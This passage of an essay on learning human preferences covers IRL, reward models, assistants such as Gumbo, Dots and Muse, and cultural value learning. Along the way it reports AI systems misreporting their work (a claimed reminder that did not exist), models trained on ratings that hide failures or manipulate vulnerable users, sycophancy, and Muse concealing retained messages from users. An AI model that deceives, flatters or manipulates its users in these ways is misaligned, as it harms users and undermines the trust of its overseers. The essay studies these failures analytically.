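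In chess, the machine could estimate how often the player makes a given mistake from her tournament games, where it can safely assume she wants to win. Suppose she loses her queen to a backward knight move in 5% of those games but in 60% of her games against her nephew. If the machine starts with a 50% probability that she wants him to win, and thinks a player who wanted that would lose the queen this way 60% of the time, seeing her do so once against him raises the probability to 92%. If she also lost her queen this way in 60% of tournament games, the probability would stay at 50%.

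Both assumptions are normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The tournament games can't show that she wants to win them. She might also make different mistakes at home, where she is relaxed and the boy is talking.

### When mistakes are informative

A known bias can make inference easier, as Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan argued in their 2019 paper *Irrationality can help reward inference*. The gym example shows how this can happen. Suppose the machine is given the costs, 1 for the membership and 16 for the exercise, but not the value of the benefits, B. If a perfectly patient person joins and exercises, the machine learns only that B is more than 17. If the naive person joins and then goes home, the machine learns that joining seemed worthwhile, so B/3 is more than 9, and that exercising didn't, so B/2 is less than 16. B is therefore between 27 and 32.

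Modeling the bias improves the machine's inference only if the model is precise. If the model used slightly steeper discounting, with k = 2, the machine would put B between about 32 and 48, which excludes the true value of 30.

People's uncertainty can also help reveal their preferences, as Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell found in 2021. Suppose an opponent offers the chess player a draw. If she could foresee the result of playing on, she would accept whenever she was going to lose and refuse whenever she was going to win, which would show only that she ranks a draw between the two. But she has to guess. If playing on will end in either a win or a loss, and she accepts the draw when her chance of winning is below 70% and refuses when it is above, then a draw is worth 70% of a win to her, counting a loss as zero.

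### Small errors in the human model

No model of human mistakes will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the learned reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between the learned reward and the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. The table shows how far off the learned reward can be in the worst case when the rest of the Boltzmann model is right.

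| What the machine gets slightly wrong | Possible distance |
|---|---|
| How reliably the person chooses (β) | 0 |
| The person's observed behavior | Close to 1 |
| The discount factor | At least 0.5 |
| The chances of different outcomes | At least 0.5 |

Even a large error in β is harmless by this measure, because it only rescales the reward. The other errors can do this much damage no matter how small they are.

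The result for observed behavior comes from cases where the player chooses two options almost equally often. If she chooses one opening in 501 of 1,000 games and another in 499, the Boltzmann formula implies that she slightly prefers the first. Miscounting two games would reverse the ranking. That mistake hardly matters if she is close to indifferent, but it could matter a lot if she cares a great deal and chooses very unreliably.

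The result for the discount factor comes from the shaping terms that can change a driver's reward without changing the route. Suppose the machine assumes a discount factor of 0.99. It can add a bonus of 990 for arriving somewhere and a penalty of 1,000 one step later, which cancel exactly at that discount factor. If the person's discount factor is really 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980 to her, and the machine wrongly attributes to her a preference of 10 for going there. A bonus and penalty ten times as large would produce an error of 100. Even if the assumed discount factor is very close to the real one, some reward that fits the data perfectly contains a large error. Published estimates of people's discount rates vary a good deal, so the assumed value may not be very close.

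Errors about outcomes work the same way. If a move has two equally likely results, adding 1,000 to the reward for the first and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the second makes no difference on average. If the chances are really 51% and 49%, the same change raises the average reward by 20.

These are worst cases, and they require rewards with large terms that almost cancel. A model with 22 features, like the one for Pittsburgh's taxi drivers, has little room for such terms, while a model with a separate weight for nearly every road in the world has much more. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the list of possible rewards could avoid some of the problem, provided the true reward stays on the list. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan found in 2022 that under certain conditions the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate reply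 that one of those conditions, that a single reward fits the data best, is not met in most real cases. They advise using IRL cautiously, examining the rewards it produces and combining it with other kinds of evidence.

### Watching someone who is still learning

People also make mistakes because they haven't yet found out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who watches films of every genre before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. A recommendation system that treats her early choices as informed ones will infer that she loves every genre.

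In their model, a learner chooses an option in each of T rounds and sees how much reward it brings. A predictor sees only the learner's choices and tries to estimate the rewards. The weaker of their two assumptions is that the learner is no-regret, meaning that her average loss per round, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks toward zero as T grows.

Finding her best option is then easy. If a chess player is trying out openings, the predictor can guess that her favorite is whichever one she played last. If rewards are between 0 and 1, following these guesses loses at most 1 more in total than she does. The same method works when she faces several situations, with an extra loss of at most 1 for each.

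The predictor can't in general learn what the other openings are worth to the player. The proof uses a player who chooses the Sicilian Defence in every game. She may enjoy all openings equally, or she may enjoy the Sicilian and get nothing from the rest. Either way, she has no regret and plays the same games. Any estimate close to one of these rewards is far from the other, so under at least one of them the predictor's total error grows in proportion to the number of games. A player who learns well soon stops playing the openings she likes less, and those games were the only evidence of how much less she liked them. If her next opponent makes the Sicilian impossible, the predictor has no basis for suggesting another opening.

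The second assumption is that she chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using her current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the truth over time. She then keeps playing every opening now and then, and the predictor can use the frequencies. If p(a) is the share of games in which she has played opening a, its estimated reward is

R(a) = (log p(a) − average of log p over all openings) / β

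up to a constant that is the same for every opening. If she plays three openings in 70%, 20% and 10% of her games and β is 1, their estimated rewards are 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. Her early, uninformed games distort these figures at first but count for less as the record grows. If her own average error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, the predictor's error shrinks at about the same rate, so halving it takes roughly four times as many games.

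The guarantee gets weaker as the least popular option gets rarer. If she plays her rarest opening in one game in a thousand, the bound is 100 times looser than if she plays it in one game in ten. The predictor also has to know β. And the Boltzmann learner behaves oddly, because she ends up knowing exactly how much she enjoys every opening and still often plays the wrong one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the formula models an inability to choose well, not exploration. They would like to replace it with a more realistic account of human limits.

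Researchers also want to know what a machine could gain by influencing the learner's choices instead of only watching. In 2019, Chan and colleagues studied a simple version in which a robot assists someone who is still finding out which of several options is best. A machine that could persuade the chess player to try the French Defence a few more times would get evidence she might never produce on her own.

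### Several imperfect experts

A machine that learns from more than one person may not need a detailed model of anyone's mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require only an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible behavior. The machine keeps only the rewards under which every person's shortfall is within that person's limit.

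Suppose three openings have rewards that add up to 1. One player always chooses the first opening, which is at most 0.1 worse than the best. Her choices alone are compatible with a reward of 1 for the first opening and 0 for the others. A second player always chooses the second opening, which is at most 0.2 worse than the best, so those rewards are no longer possible. Adding a person never enlarges the set of possible rewards, and Kim and colleagues show exactly when it shrinks the set. They also prove that the machine can come close to the right set even if nobody behaves nearly optimally, as long as the group covers enough of the alternatives. In some of their examples, maximum-entropy IRL and methods based on ranking the demonstrators keep making a large error that this method avoids.

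A reward that is the same for every opening always passes, so the machine needs another rule to exclude it. The limits also have to be correct. If the second player is really 0.3 short of the best, the machine will discard the true reward. To set the limits, someone has to judge how good each person is at getting what the group is assumed to want, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that this kind of judgment can't be derived from behavior. But the judgment is a modest one, since a coach could probably give a rough limit for each player without being able to describe a single bias.

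### How far ahead people look

A chess player may lose her queen because she looked two moves ahead and the trap was three moves deep. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds this limit into the planner. Google's route planner has a similar limit, but it is the same everywhere, while people look less far ahead under time pressure. The method trains several imagined planners that add up the same reward over different numbers of steps, such as 2, 3, 5 or 10. A separate network learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

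The researchers tested the model on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. In episodes not used for training, it predicted the pedestrians' next action correctly 65% of the time, compared with 55% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. For the drivers, the figures were 72% and 63%.

The reward it learned was consistent with the one from the standard method, so the improvement seems to have come mainly from the planner. By Christiano's argument, better predictions can't show that the division between reward and foresight is correct. More direct evidence is that measures based on the inferred foresight correlated with how anxious and impulsive people said they were in questionnaires. The questionnaires were separate from the task, so there would be no particular reason to expect this correlation if the model had merely found a convenient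 way to fit the button presses. This evidence still depends on people describing themselves fairly accurately.

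## Language models and personal assistants that learn from their users

Questionnaires gather evidence of what people want by asking them instead of only watching them. Companies that build chatbots do this on a much larger scale. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and infer a reward from the choices. Products that use this method have hundreds of millions of users.

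### A reward from comparisons

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β set to 1. Suppose a chatbot drafts three notes declining a wedding invitation. If people prefer the warm note to the plain one 75% of the time, the warm note's score is higher by ln 3, or 1.10. If they prefer the plain note to the curt one 60% of the time, the plain note's score is higher by ln 1.5, or 0.41. The warm note's score is then about 1.5 higher than the curt one's, so the model predicts that people would prefer the warm note 82% of the time, although nobody has compared the two.

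A chatbot can write any number of answers, so developers train a neural network, the reward model, to estimate a score from a request and an answer. Each comparison pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other one's down. The push is stronger when the choice was more surprising given the current scores. It is about ten times as strong if the two scores were equal as it is if the preferred answer was already 3 points ahead.

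Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write answers with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting from its original behavior. In theory, the best chatbot is the one you get by multiplying each answer's original probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescaling. If the chatbot originally wrote the warm note 10% of the time, the plain one 60% and the curt one 30%, then with λ = 0.5 the shares become 55%, 37% and 8%. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is another proxy, reliable only for answers similar to those people compared. Without the penalty, training would push the chatbot toward answers that the reward model overrates.

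In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used about 900 comparisons of short clips to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3, using about 40 contractors to judge the model's answers. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, even when the original was over 100 times larger.

Comparisons have an advantage over watching people in daily life. Both options were on the screen, so the machine can be given the exact set the person chose from, which avoids the mistake about the shopper and the flashy peanuts. But contractors don't bear the consequences of their choices the way a driver who picks a slow road does, since they never have to take the medical advice they pick. The scores also don't measure how much each request matters. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one request wouldn't change any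 of the predicted choices, so comparisons can't show that a mistake about medicine is worse than a clumsy poem.

### Language models and inverse reinforcement learning

Developers also pay people to write good answers, which the chatbot learns to imitate before any comparisons begin. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually learns from demonstrations like these, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews language-model alignment as an IRL problem. The state is the text so far, an action adds the next word or piece of a word, and the new state is the longer text. The effect of every action is therefore known and fixed, and only the reward is unknown.

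Under the maximum-entropy formula from the taxi study, a chatbot that has learned to imitate people has already learned a kind of reward, but it measures how often people write something. People often prefer answers they could not have written themselves, and comparisons between answers can reveal that preference.

Small errors can also accumulate, as they did for the simulated Minecraft builders, because the chatbot is trained to continue human text but has to continue its own when in use. An IRL method can compare whole answers written by the chatbot with human ones and adjust the reward until the two are hard to tell apart. Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2024 that an IRL version of imitation kept the answers more varied while performing well. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) argues for the same general approach.

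### Watching a screen

All this teaches a chatbot what people tend to like. A personal assistant has to find out what one particular person wants, and few people would put up with thousands of comparisons. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, get the information from things people do on their computers anyway. Their software works as follows:

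1. It takes in something new, such as an email or a series of screenshots, and discards anything the user would probably not want on record, such as a bank password.
2. A language model explains what the observation suggests about the user, turns this into a statement, and gives the statement a confidence from 1 to 10. It also estimates how quickly the statement will go out of date.
3. The software searches its earlier statements for related ones.
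4. The language model rewrites the related statements, with new confidence levels, in light of the new evidence.

When a wedding invitation appeared on the screen, the software recorded with full confidence that the user was invited, and with a confidence of 4 that the user needed to buy or rent a suit. In another case, it had recorded with a confidence of 6 that the user sometimes looked at ice cream recipes while writing. After the user sent recipes to a colleague during a meeting, it changed this to "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. The procedure resembles Bayesian updating, but it has no formula for how likely each observation would be, and the confidence is just the number the language model writes down.

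Eighteen people let the software read 200 of their emails and then judged a sample of its statements. They marked 76% as correct, including every statement with the highest confidence. In a second study, the software monitored the screens of five people for five days, and 79% of its statements were correct.

A simpler version that couldn't look up or revise earlier statements did almost as well on the emails, with 74%, presumably because many true statements about people are easy to make. Shaikh and colleagues put more weight on whether the confidence levels were realistic. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth (1 for a correct statement, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, and a version that revised its statements but couldn't search the older ones scored 0.36.

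This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that gave every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.18. In the screen study, the system scored 0.28, worse than the 0.17 that a constant 79% would have scored. Shaikh and colleagues found that most of the error came from too little confidence, which they consider safer than too much. The confidence levels seem good enough to pick out the safest statements, but an assistant that used them as probabilities when deciding whether to book a hotel would ask the user more often than necessary.

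The five people in the screen study also received suggestions from Gumbo, an assistant built on these statements. They rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One participant loved planning trips, and Gumbo had inferred this, so it offered a few ideas for their honeymoon instead of a complete itinerary. An engineer listing features for a travel program would probably not have included enjoyment of planning.

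In the email study, the software mistook the contents of a phishing email for a participant's own interests, with fairly high confidence. Drivers choose their own routes, but strangers write much of what appears on a user's screen, and some of them may learn to write text meant to influence the assistant. The participants were few and mostly well educated, and those in the screen study were acquaintances of the researchers, or acquaintances of acquaintances. One of them said that without the trust that came from this connection, "I would never install this thing."

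### Dots and Muse

Commercial assistants now make similar inferences for far more people. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT reviews past conversations in the background and updates its record of a user's preferences, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. In the company's example, a traveler to Singapore gets a plan built around wildlife photography, quiet dinners and strong air conditioning. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources can include files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. Users can read and correct a summary of the record, but according to the headline of Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, OpenAI admits that users can't see all of it.

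Two products launched in September 2026, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, also act on what they infer. Each has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working when the user is away. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and can suggest or complete the next step in a project. Muse can connect to a user's email, calendar, car and home. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that Muse can fill out forms and negotiate without further instructions once a user has shared a goal.

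Both companies limit what the assistants may do unasked. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a TV its user bought a few weeks earlier. The dot checks the store's policy by itself but waits for approval before requesting a refund. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, notes that purchases within ChatGPT also need approval. Waiting for approval is close to the best policy for an uncertain robot in the off-switch game, except that Rob works out for himself when to ask, while here the companies and users largely decide in advance. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes controls that include rules written by the user and a separate check before a dot acts.

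Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that everything Muse does in the outside world also passes through a separate check called the Sentinel, which the agent can't override. Carey proposed a similarly independent safeguard for off switches. Sheasha, a vice president at Meta, expects Muse to keep making mistakes and says letting it run unattended "didn't always work out as planned" in the company's own trials.

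Correcting what an assistant has recorded about a user is harder than refusing a purchase. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined Muse's internal instructions and found that every hour Muse updates its files on users and on the people they mention, who may never have used Muse. It tries to infer goals that users "have not said out loud". Users can open many of these files. Meta didn't dispute the findings, and said users stay in control and can tell Muse to forget specific things. But the original message may stay in the chat after Muse has "forgotten" it, and the instructions told Muse not to mention this.

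### Ratings from people who see only part of the work

One participant in the Gumbo study wanted to watch a basketball game during working hours, and Gumbo displayed a message saying that it had scheduled reminders. But Gumbo had no access to the computer's notifications, so there were no reminders. If the participant had rated this help as soon as the message appeared, the rating would probably have been high.

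Suppose an assistant succeeds at 70% of its tasks. A success is worth 10 to the user, an admitted failure is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user relies on the bad result. An honest assistant has an average value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, while one that always reports success has an average value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. But if users believe 95% of the dishonest assistant's reports, they will rate it at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25. Training on these ratings would favor the dishonest assistant until users learned how often it was lying.

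In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Leon Lang and colleagues proved that when judges see only part of what a system does, training on their comparisons can lead the system to make its work look better than it is or to spend too much effort making good work visible. A system with an accurate model of what the judges saw and believed can sometimes recover the true reward, but in other cases several rewards fit the judgments equally well.

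A 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found evidence that this happens with real people. People with limited time judged whether a language model's answers were correct. After training on human feedback, the model was more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 18 points for programming problems.

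As a safeguard, approval has the same weakness. Someone who approves a refund request has probably read the dot's summary of the store's policy but not the policy itself. Muse's files and logs could help, but few people will read them before approving a refund.

### Changing the preferences it measures

Nearly all the methods described so far assume that people's preferences stay the same while a machine learns them. An assistant that talks to someone every day may change them. Suppose it could spend a year steering a user's free evenings in one of these ways:

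| Plan | Value by her wishes at the start | Value by her wishes at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her evenings alone | 5 | 5 |
| Get her used to watching short videos | 3 | 8 |
| Coax her into learning the piano | 3 | 8 |

An assistant that maximizes her satisfaction at the end of the year will choose the videos or the piano. One that follows her original wishes will leave her alone, as will one that needs the approval of both her earlier and later selves. Many people would be grateful for the piano lessons and resent the videos, but no rule based only on these numbers can distinguish them.

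Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They extended the Markov decision process so that the machine's actions can change the person's reward function, and compared eight ways of deciding which version of the person should count. Each was either too cautious or could give the machine a reason to influence people in ways they would object to. Carroll and colleagues concluded that there may be no straightforward solution.

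Later work suggests that the first kind of failure is easy to produce. In late 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. An average over all users would barely have shown the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered people too much. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

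Muse keeps track of what influences people. Time found an example in its instructions that read "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM", and reported that agents pass on anonymized lessons about when nudges are most persuasive. Suppose a user accepts 30% of Muse's suggestions at noon and 60% late in the evening. She may have more time to think about them then, or she may be too tired to say no. An assistant designed to get its suggestions accepted will wait until 10 PM in either case. The instructions don't show that Muse has changed what anyone wants, but they show that it collects the information it would need to do so. Shaikh and colleagues warn about the same risk, and recommend keeping such records on the user's own computer or private servers.

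### What language models know about people

In December 2022, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in Quanta Magazine that machines would have to grasp humanlike concepts before they could be taught ethical ones. She called this AI's most important open problem, and thought that notions like kindness depended far too much on context for the inverse reinforcement learning methods of the time to handle.

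For everyday concepts, this objection is now mostly out of date. The software that guessed its user needed a suit relied on Llama 3.3, a freely available language model much weaker than the one behind Dots, and nobody had programmed it with a rule about weddings. The harder question now is whether a machine that understands what people mean will act on it, a distinction Soares illustrated with contraception.

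Some of this knowledge is what an observer of the chess player lacked, since behavior alone can't separate preferences from mistakes. People write that losing a queen was a blunder, and they complain about gym memberships they never use. Writing is behavior too, so a machine still has to assume that people usually mean what they write. But that assumption is much easier to accept than a complete theory of human error.

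The gym example also shows the limits of this help, because someone who wants to be fit and someone who likes having memberships behaved identically in it. If a language model has learned from its training text that 95% of such people want to be fit, its estimate will stay at 95% however many times the member goes home without exercising. This is a good guess for most people, but one member in twenty will keep getting unwanted reminders until she objects. The training text also contains its writers' prejudices, including their disregard for many animals. Language models therefore supply many of the missing assumptions, but these are about people in general, so an assistant still has to ask the person it works for what they want.

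Shaikh and colleagues point out that a very good model of a user might help with things that aren't good for that user, such as canceling meetings with an academic supervisor to make time for ice cream, though they joke that they couldn't agree on whether this would be a failure.

### Why developers still write principles down

Developers have therefore partly returned to specifying what they want. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022. In this method, a language model compares pairs of answers according to a written list of principles, and a reward model learns from these comparisons as well as from human ones. Since 2024, OpenAI has published a Model Spec, a long document about how its models should behave.

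A reward model turns thousands of judgments into numbers that nobody can interpret. The public can criticize a written principle, and its writers can change it by editing a sentence. It can also cover situations that no contractor has compared, and rule out behavior that people reward, such as flattery. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues gave a more philosophical reason in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argued that an assistant should follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected could agree on, instead of trying to satisfy preferences that may be unstable or incomplete.

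Principles in ordinary language are also less brittle than a reward function. The delivery robot's reward of minus one per minute had no meaning beyond the arithmetic. If its designer had written "deliver parcels quickly without doing damage", a modern language model would have taken "damage" to include damage to the lawn. But the designer would still have left much unsaid. A rule that requires approval for "sensitive" actions doesn't settle whether canceling a dinner reservation is sensitive, so the machine has to work out what the rule's author meant, much as it would with Alice's reward under inverse reward design.

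Written instructions also express the wishes of whoever writes them, who is usually not the user. For example, Meta instructed Muse not to mention that "forgotten" messages may still be visible. The better Muse is at following instructions, the more reliably it will keep this from its users.

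## Learning values from different cultural groups: whose preferences count

An assistant that serves its user perfectly may still treat other people badly, so it also needs to know how much weight to give those people's interests. One proposal is for it to learn this from the people around it. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could learn a group's level of altruism from how its members play a video game. Rajesh Rao, the senior researcher, argues in a University of Washington article (2025) that nobody should hard-code one universal set of values into AI. He suggests that a company could instead fine-tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it in that culture.

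### Giving away onions

The researchers recruited 300 US adults online; 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Everyone played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which a cook puts three onions in a pot and earns 10 points for delivering the soup. A second cook worked in the other half of the kitchen, where the onions were much further from the stove, and kept calling for help. Participants didn't know that this cook was a computer program. They could leave an onion for it on a counter between the two halves, but that took time away from their own soup. The researchers expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier studies had found Latinos in the US to be more collectivist.

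In the first one-minute round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, or about one onion for every four soups. White participants gave away 0.14, or about one for every seven. Sharing varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports a gap of 0.4 standard deviations between the groups. If the scores followed bell curves, a random Latino participant would share more than a random White participant about 61% of the time.

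The training data were 2,958 short sequences of moves from the first round, each starting when a participant picked up an onion. In 476 of them, the participant gave the onion away. The researchers used maximum-entropy IRL, as in the Pittsburgh taxi study, but replaced the weighted sum of features with a small neural network. The network computed a reward from 18 numbers describing the situation, such as the cook's position and whether the other cook had an onion. The algorithm adjusted this reward to make the resulting behavior match the participants'.

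On a scale where an onion in the cook's own pot is worth 1, the learned value of the other cook having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. To compare whole agents, the researchers divided the average reward per step for sharing an onion by the average for cooking with it. They also trained two reference agents, one only on sequences that ended in sharing and one only on the rest.

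| Agent's training data | Sharing ratio |
|---|---|
| Only sequences without sharing | 0.43 |
| White participants | 0.45 |
| Latino participants | 0.65 |
| Only sequences with sharing | 0.78 |

The agents differed more than the people did. Latino participants shared 1.7 times as much as White participants, but the agent that learned from them valued the other cook having an onion 3.4 times as highly as the agent that learned from White participants. Measured by the sharing ratio, the agent that learned from White participants was almost the same as one that had never seen anybody share. A weight doesn't have to grow in proportion to the behavior it produces, so the larger difference between the agents isn't necessarily an error. But anyone who reads the weights as amounts of altruism will overestimate the difference between the groups.

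### New kitchens and a donation game

Oliveira and colleagues then tested the learned rewards in six new kitchens without further training. The sharing ratio ranged from 0.53 to 0.81 for the agent trained on data from Latino participants and from 0.32 to 0.50 for the other agent. Oddly, the highest ratio came from a kitchen where sharing an onion took more steps than cooking with it.

In a more ambitious test, the agent had some money and could give one unit at each step to a poorer agent. Both had unpredictable expenses. The researchers manually matched "the other cook has an onion" to "the other agent has money" and reused the learned weights. The agent also received a reward of 1 at each step for having money and a penalty of 1 if it ran out.

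The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often, which follows almost directly from its weights. It received a reward of 0.27 for each step the other agent was solvent and a penalty of 2 for each step it was broke itself. It should therefore accept up to a 13.5% extra chance of being broke for a step to keep the other agent solvent for one. The agent trained on White participants should accept only 4%. The test shows an advantage of learning a reward instead of copying moves, since copied kitchen moves would give an agent no way to decide what to do with money. But a person had to specify how onions corresponded to money, and no people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the Latino participants would have given more in it.

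### How much of this is culture?

The White group was 78% female and the Latino group 52%. Men shared more than women, and the effect of gender was twice as large as the difference between the two cultural groups. The cultural difference remained when the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics, but the agents learned from each group's unadjusted moves. The agent trained on Latino participants therefore learned behavior that partly reflected the group's higher proportion of men.

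Group membership is also a poor predictor of how much any one person shares. The published statistics imply that it accounts for about 4% of the variation in sharing, and the earlier version of the study reports that gender, age, race and politics together account for only 8%. A company that set an assistant's generosity by its user's ethnicity would misjudge many users.

Sharing also changed quickly. In the second round, participants moved to the harder side of the kitchen, and the program helped half of them. When the helped participants returned to the easier side, they shared roughly twice as much as before, while the others hardly changed. One minute of help made a larger proportional difference to sharing than group membership did. The gap between the groups was statistically significant only in the first round.

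Participants received the same payment however many soups they delivered, so they lost points by sharing but no money. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the gap might be different with money at stake, and that one narrow task may not capture a culture's values. They cite a study in which Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. The onion study is good evidence that IRL can detect a difference in average behavior and apply it to a related task, but weak evidence that a machine can learn a culture's values this way.

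### Copying the concern that people show

Even a perfect version of this experiment couldn't show whether people share enough. One onion for every seven soups might be stingy, and so might one for every four. A machine that learns from either group will adopt that group's standard, and one that learns from people who never share will learn not to share. Oliveira and colleagues warn that a machine could pick up prejudice and discrimination in the same way. They suggest filtering what the machine learns from and what it does, but someone has to decide what to block, and the observed behavior can't show what that should be.

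The learned reward also reflected the other cook's needs only as far as participants were willing to help. Suppose an onion is worth 1 to the participant and 3 to the other cook, who has much further to walk. A participant who cares 0.27 times as much about the other cook as about herself gains 0.81 by sharing and loses 1, so she keeps the onion. A machine that counted both cooks equally would share it, because 3 is more than 1.

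### Adding up preferences

Russell favors counting everyone's preferences directly. In Gardels, *Human-Compatible AI*, an exchange in *Noema*, he says that no one he knows in the field wants to install a single set of human values. He proposes that machines learn a separate model of each person's preferences, billions of them if necessary. A machine that maximized the total satisfaction of these preferences would automatically respect cultural differences when its actions affected only one culture. When its actions affected several, it would have to make trade-offs, as a government or company would.

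This approach relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Harsanyi showed that if people agree about the probabilities of future events, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities:

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

Neither the theorem nor people's choices determine what the weights should be. As with the drivers, choices don't reveal the scale of anyone's rewards. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much more satisfaction from everything than other people do that a machine maximizing the sum would give it everything. Choices alone don't show whether someone is a utility monster.

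The weighted sum has to change when people disagree about the future. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) examines this problem for a machine with several owners. Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. They want their robot to do different things, and each gets 1 if the robot follows their wishes and 0 if it doesn't. Each expects 0.5 if the robot tosses a coin to decide whom to obey, but 0.8 if it obeys Ana when it rains and Ben when it doesn't. In general, the weights should shift toward people whose predictions come true. Everyone prefers this arrangement because "they think they are right," according to lecture slides from UC Berkeley.

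CHAI (2020), the research center Russell leads, describes the extension of Harsanyi's theorem to people with different beliefs as important for cooperation across cultures. But the weights can become very unequal. If Ana and Ben each keep their beliefs unchanged for ten days and it rains on eight of those days, Ana ends up with 4,096 times Ben's weight. Both agreed to this in advance, but Ben may reasonably object that he shouldn't lose his say in how the household runs because he is bad at forecasting.

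People also have a reason to lie to a machine that combines their stated preferences. In the household that disagrees about the heating, a machine that averaged the requests for 17 and 23 degrees would choose 20, but the person who wants 17 could get it by asking for 11. In 2020, CHAI reported unpublished work on rules that would give people a reason to be honest.

### People who want others to suffer

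Suppose 30 people would each gain 1 unit of utility from watching a stranger's humiliation, and the stranger would lose 20. The sum is +10, so a machine that counts every preference equally will arrange the humiliation. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell proposes giving preferences of this kind zero weight. The sum is then −20, and the machine leaves the stranger alone. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell's gut feeling is that programmers could reduce the weight of harmful preferences.

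Most people would probably agree about sadism, but the machine first has to recognize it. A participant who never gives away an onion may be spiteful, indifferent or simply trying to get a high score, and any of these motives would produce the same behavior in the game. The slides also group pride and envy with sadism, although they are harder cases. Someone who objects to a neighbor's enormous salary may be envious or may think it unfair, so giving the objection zero weight means taking a side in a political argument.

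Russell told *Noema* that a stranger's right to life outweighs, "every time", a religious belief that requires killing the stranger. Adding up everyone's preferences wouldn't guarantee this, because enough believers could outweigh one victim. He seems to rely on a moral rule that limits the sum, and that rule can't come from people's behavior alone, since some people behave as if they reject it.

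### Preferences about changing preferences

People's preferences also change, sometimes because a machine has influenced them. According to Quanta Magazine, Russell suggests that machines learn "meta-preferences", which are people's preferences about how their preferences may be changed. Learning these could help a machine distinguish the piano lessons from the short videos in the earlier example, because the user might welcome one influence and reject the other.

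But meta-preferences may also be the result of influence. Russell thinks people acquire some of their preferences by a process resembling IRL, in which they adopt preferences that would explain the behavior of the people around them. He adds that culture and propaganda shape what people want in ways that serve those in power. A girl who grows up where no women go to university may not want to go, and may disapprove of anyone who tries to change her mind. A machine that respected both preferences would help keep her out of university. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, another of Russell's essays, lists changing preferences, malicious people and the comparison of different people's preferences among open research problems.

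### The case against preferences

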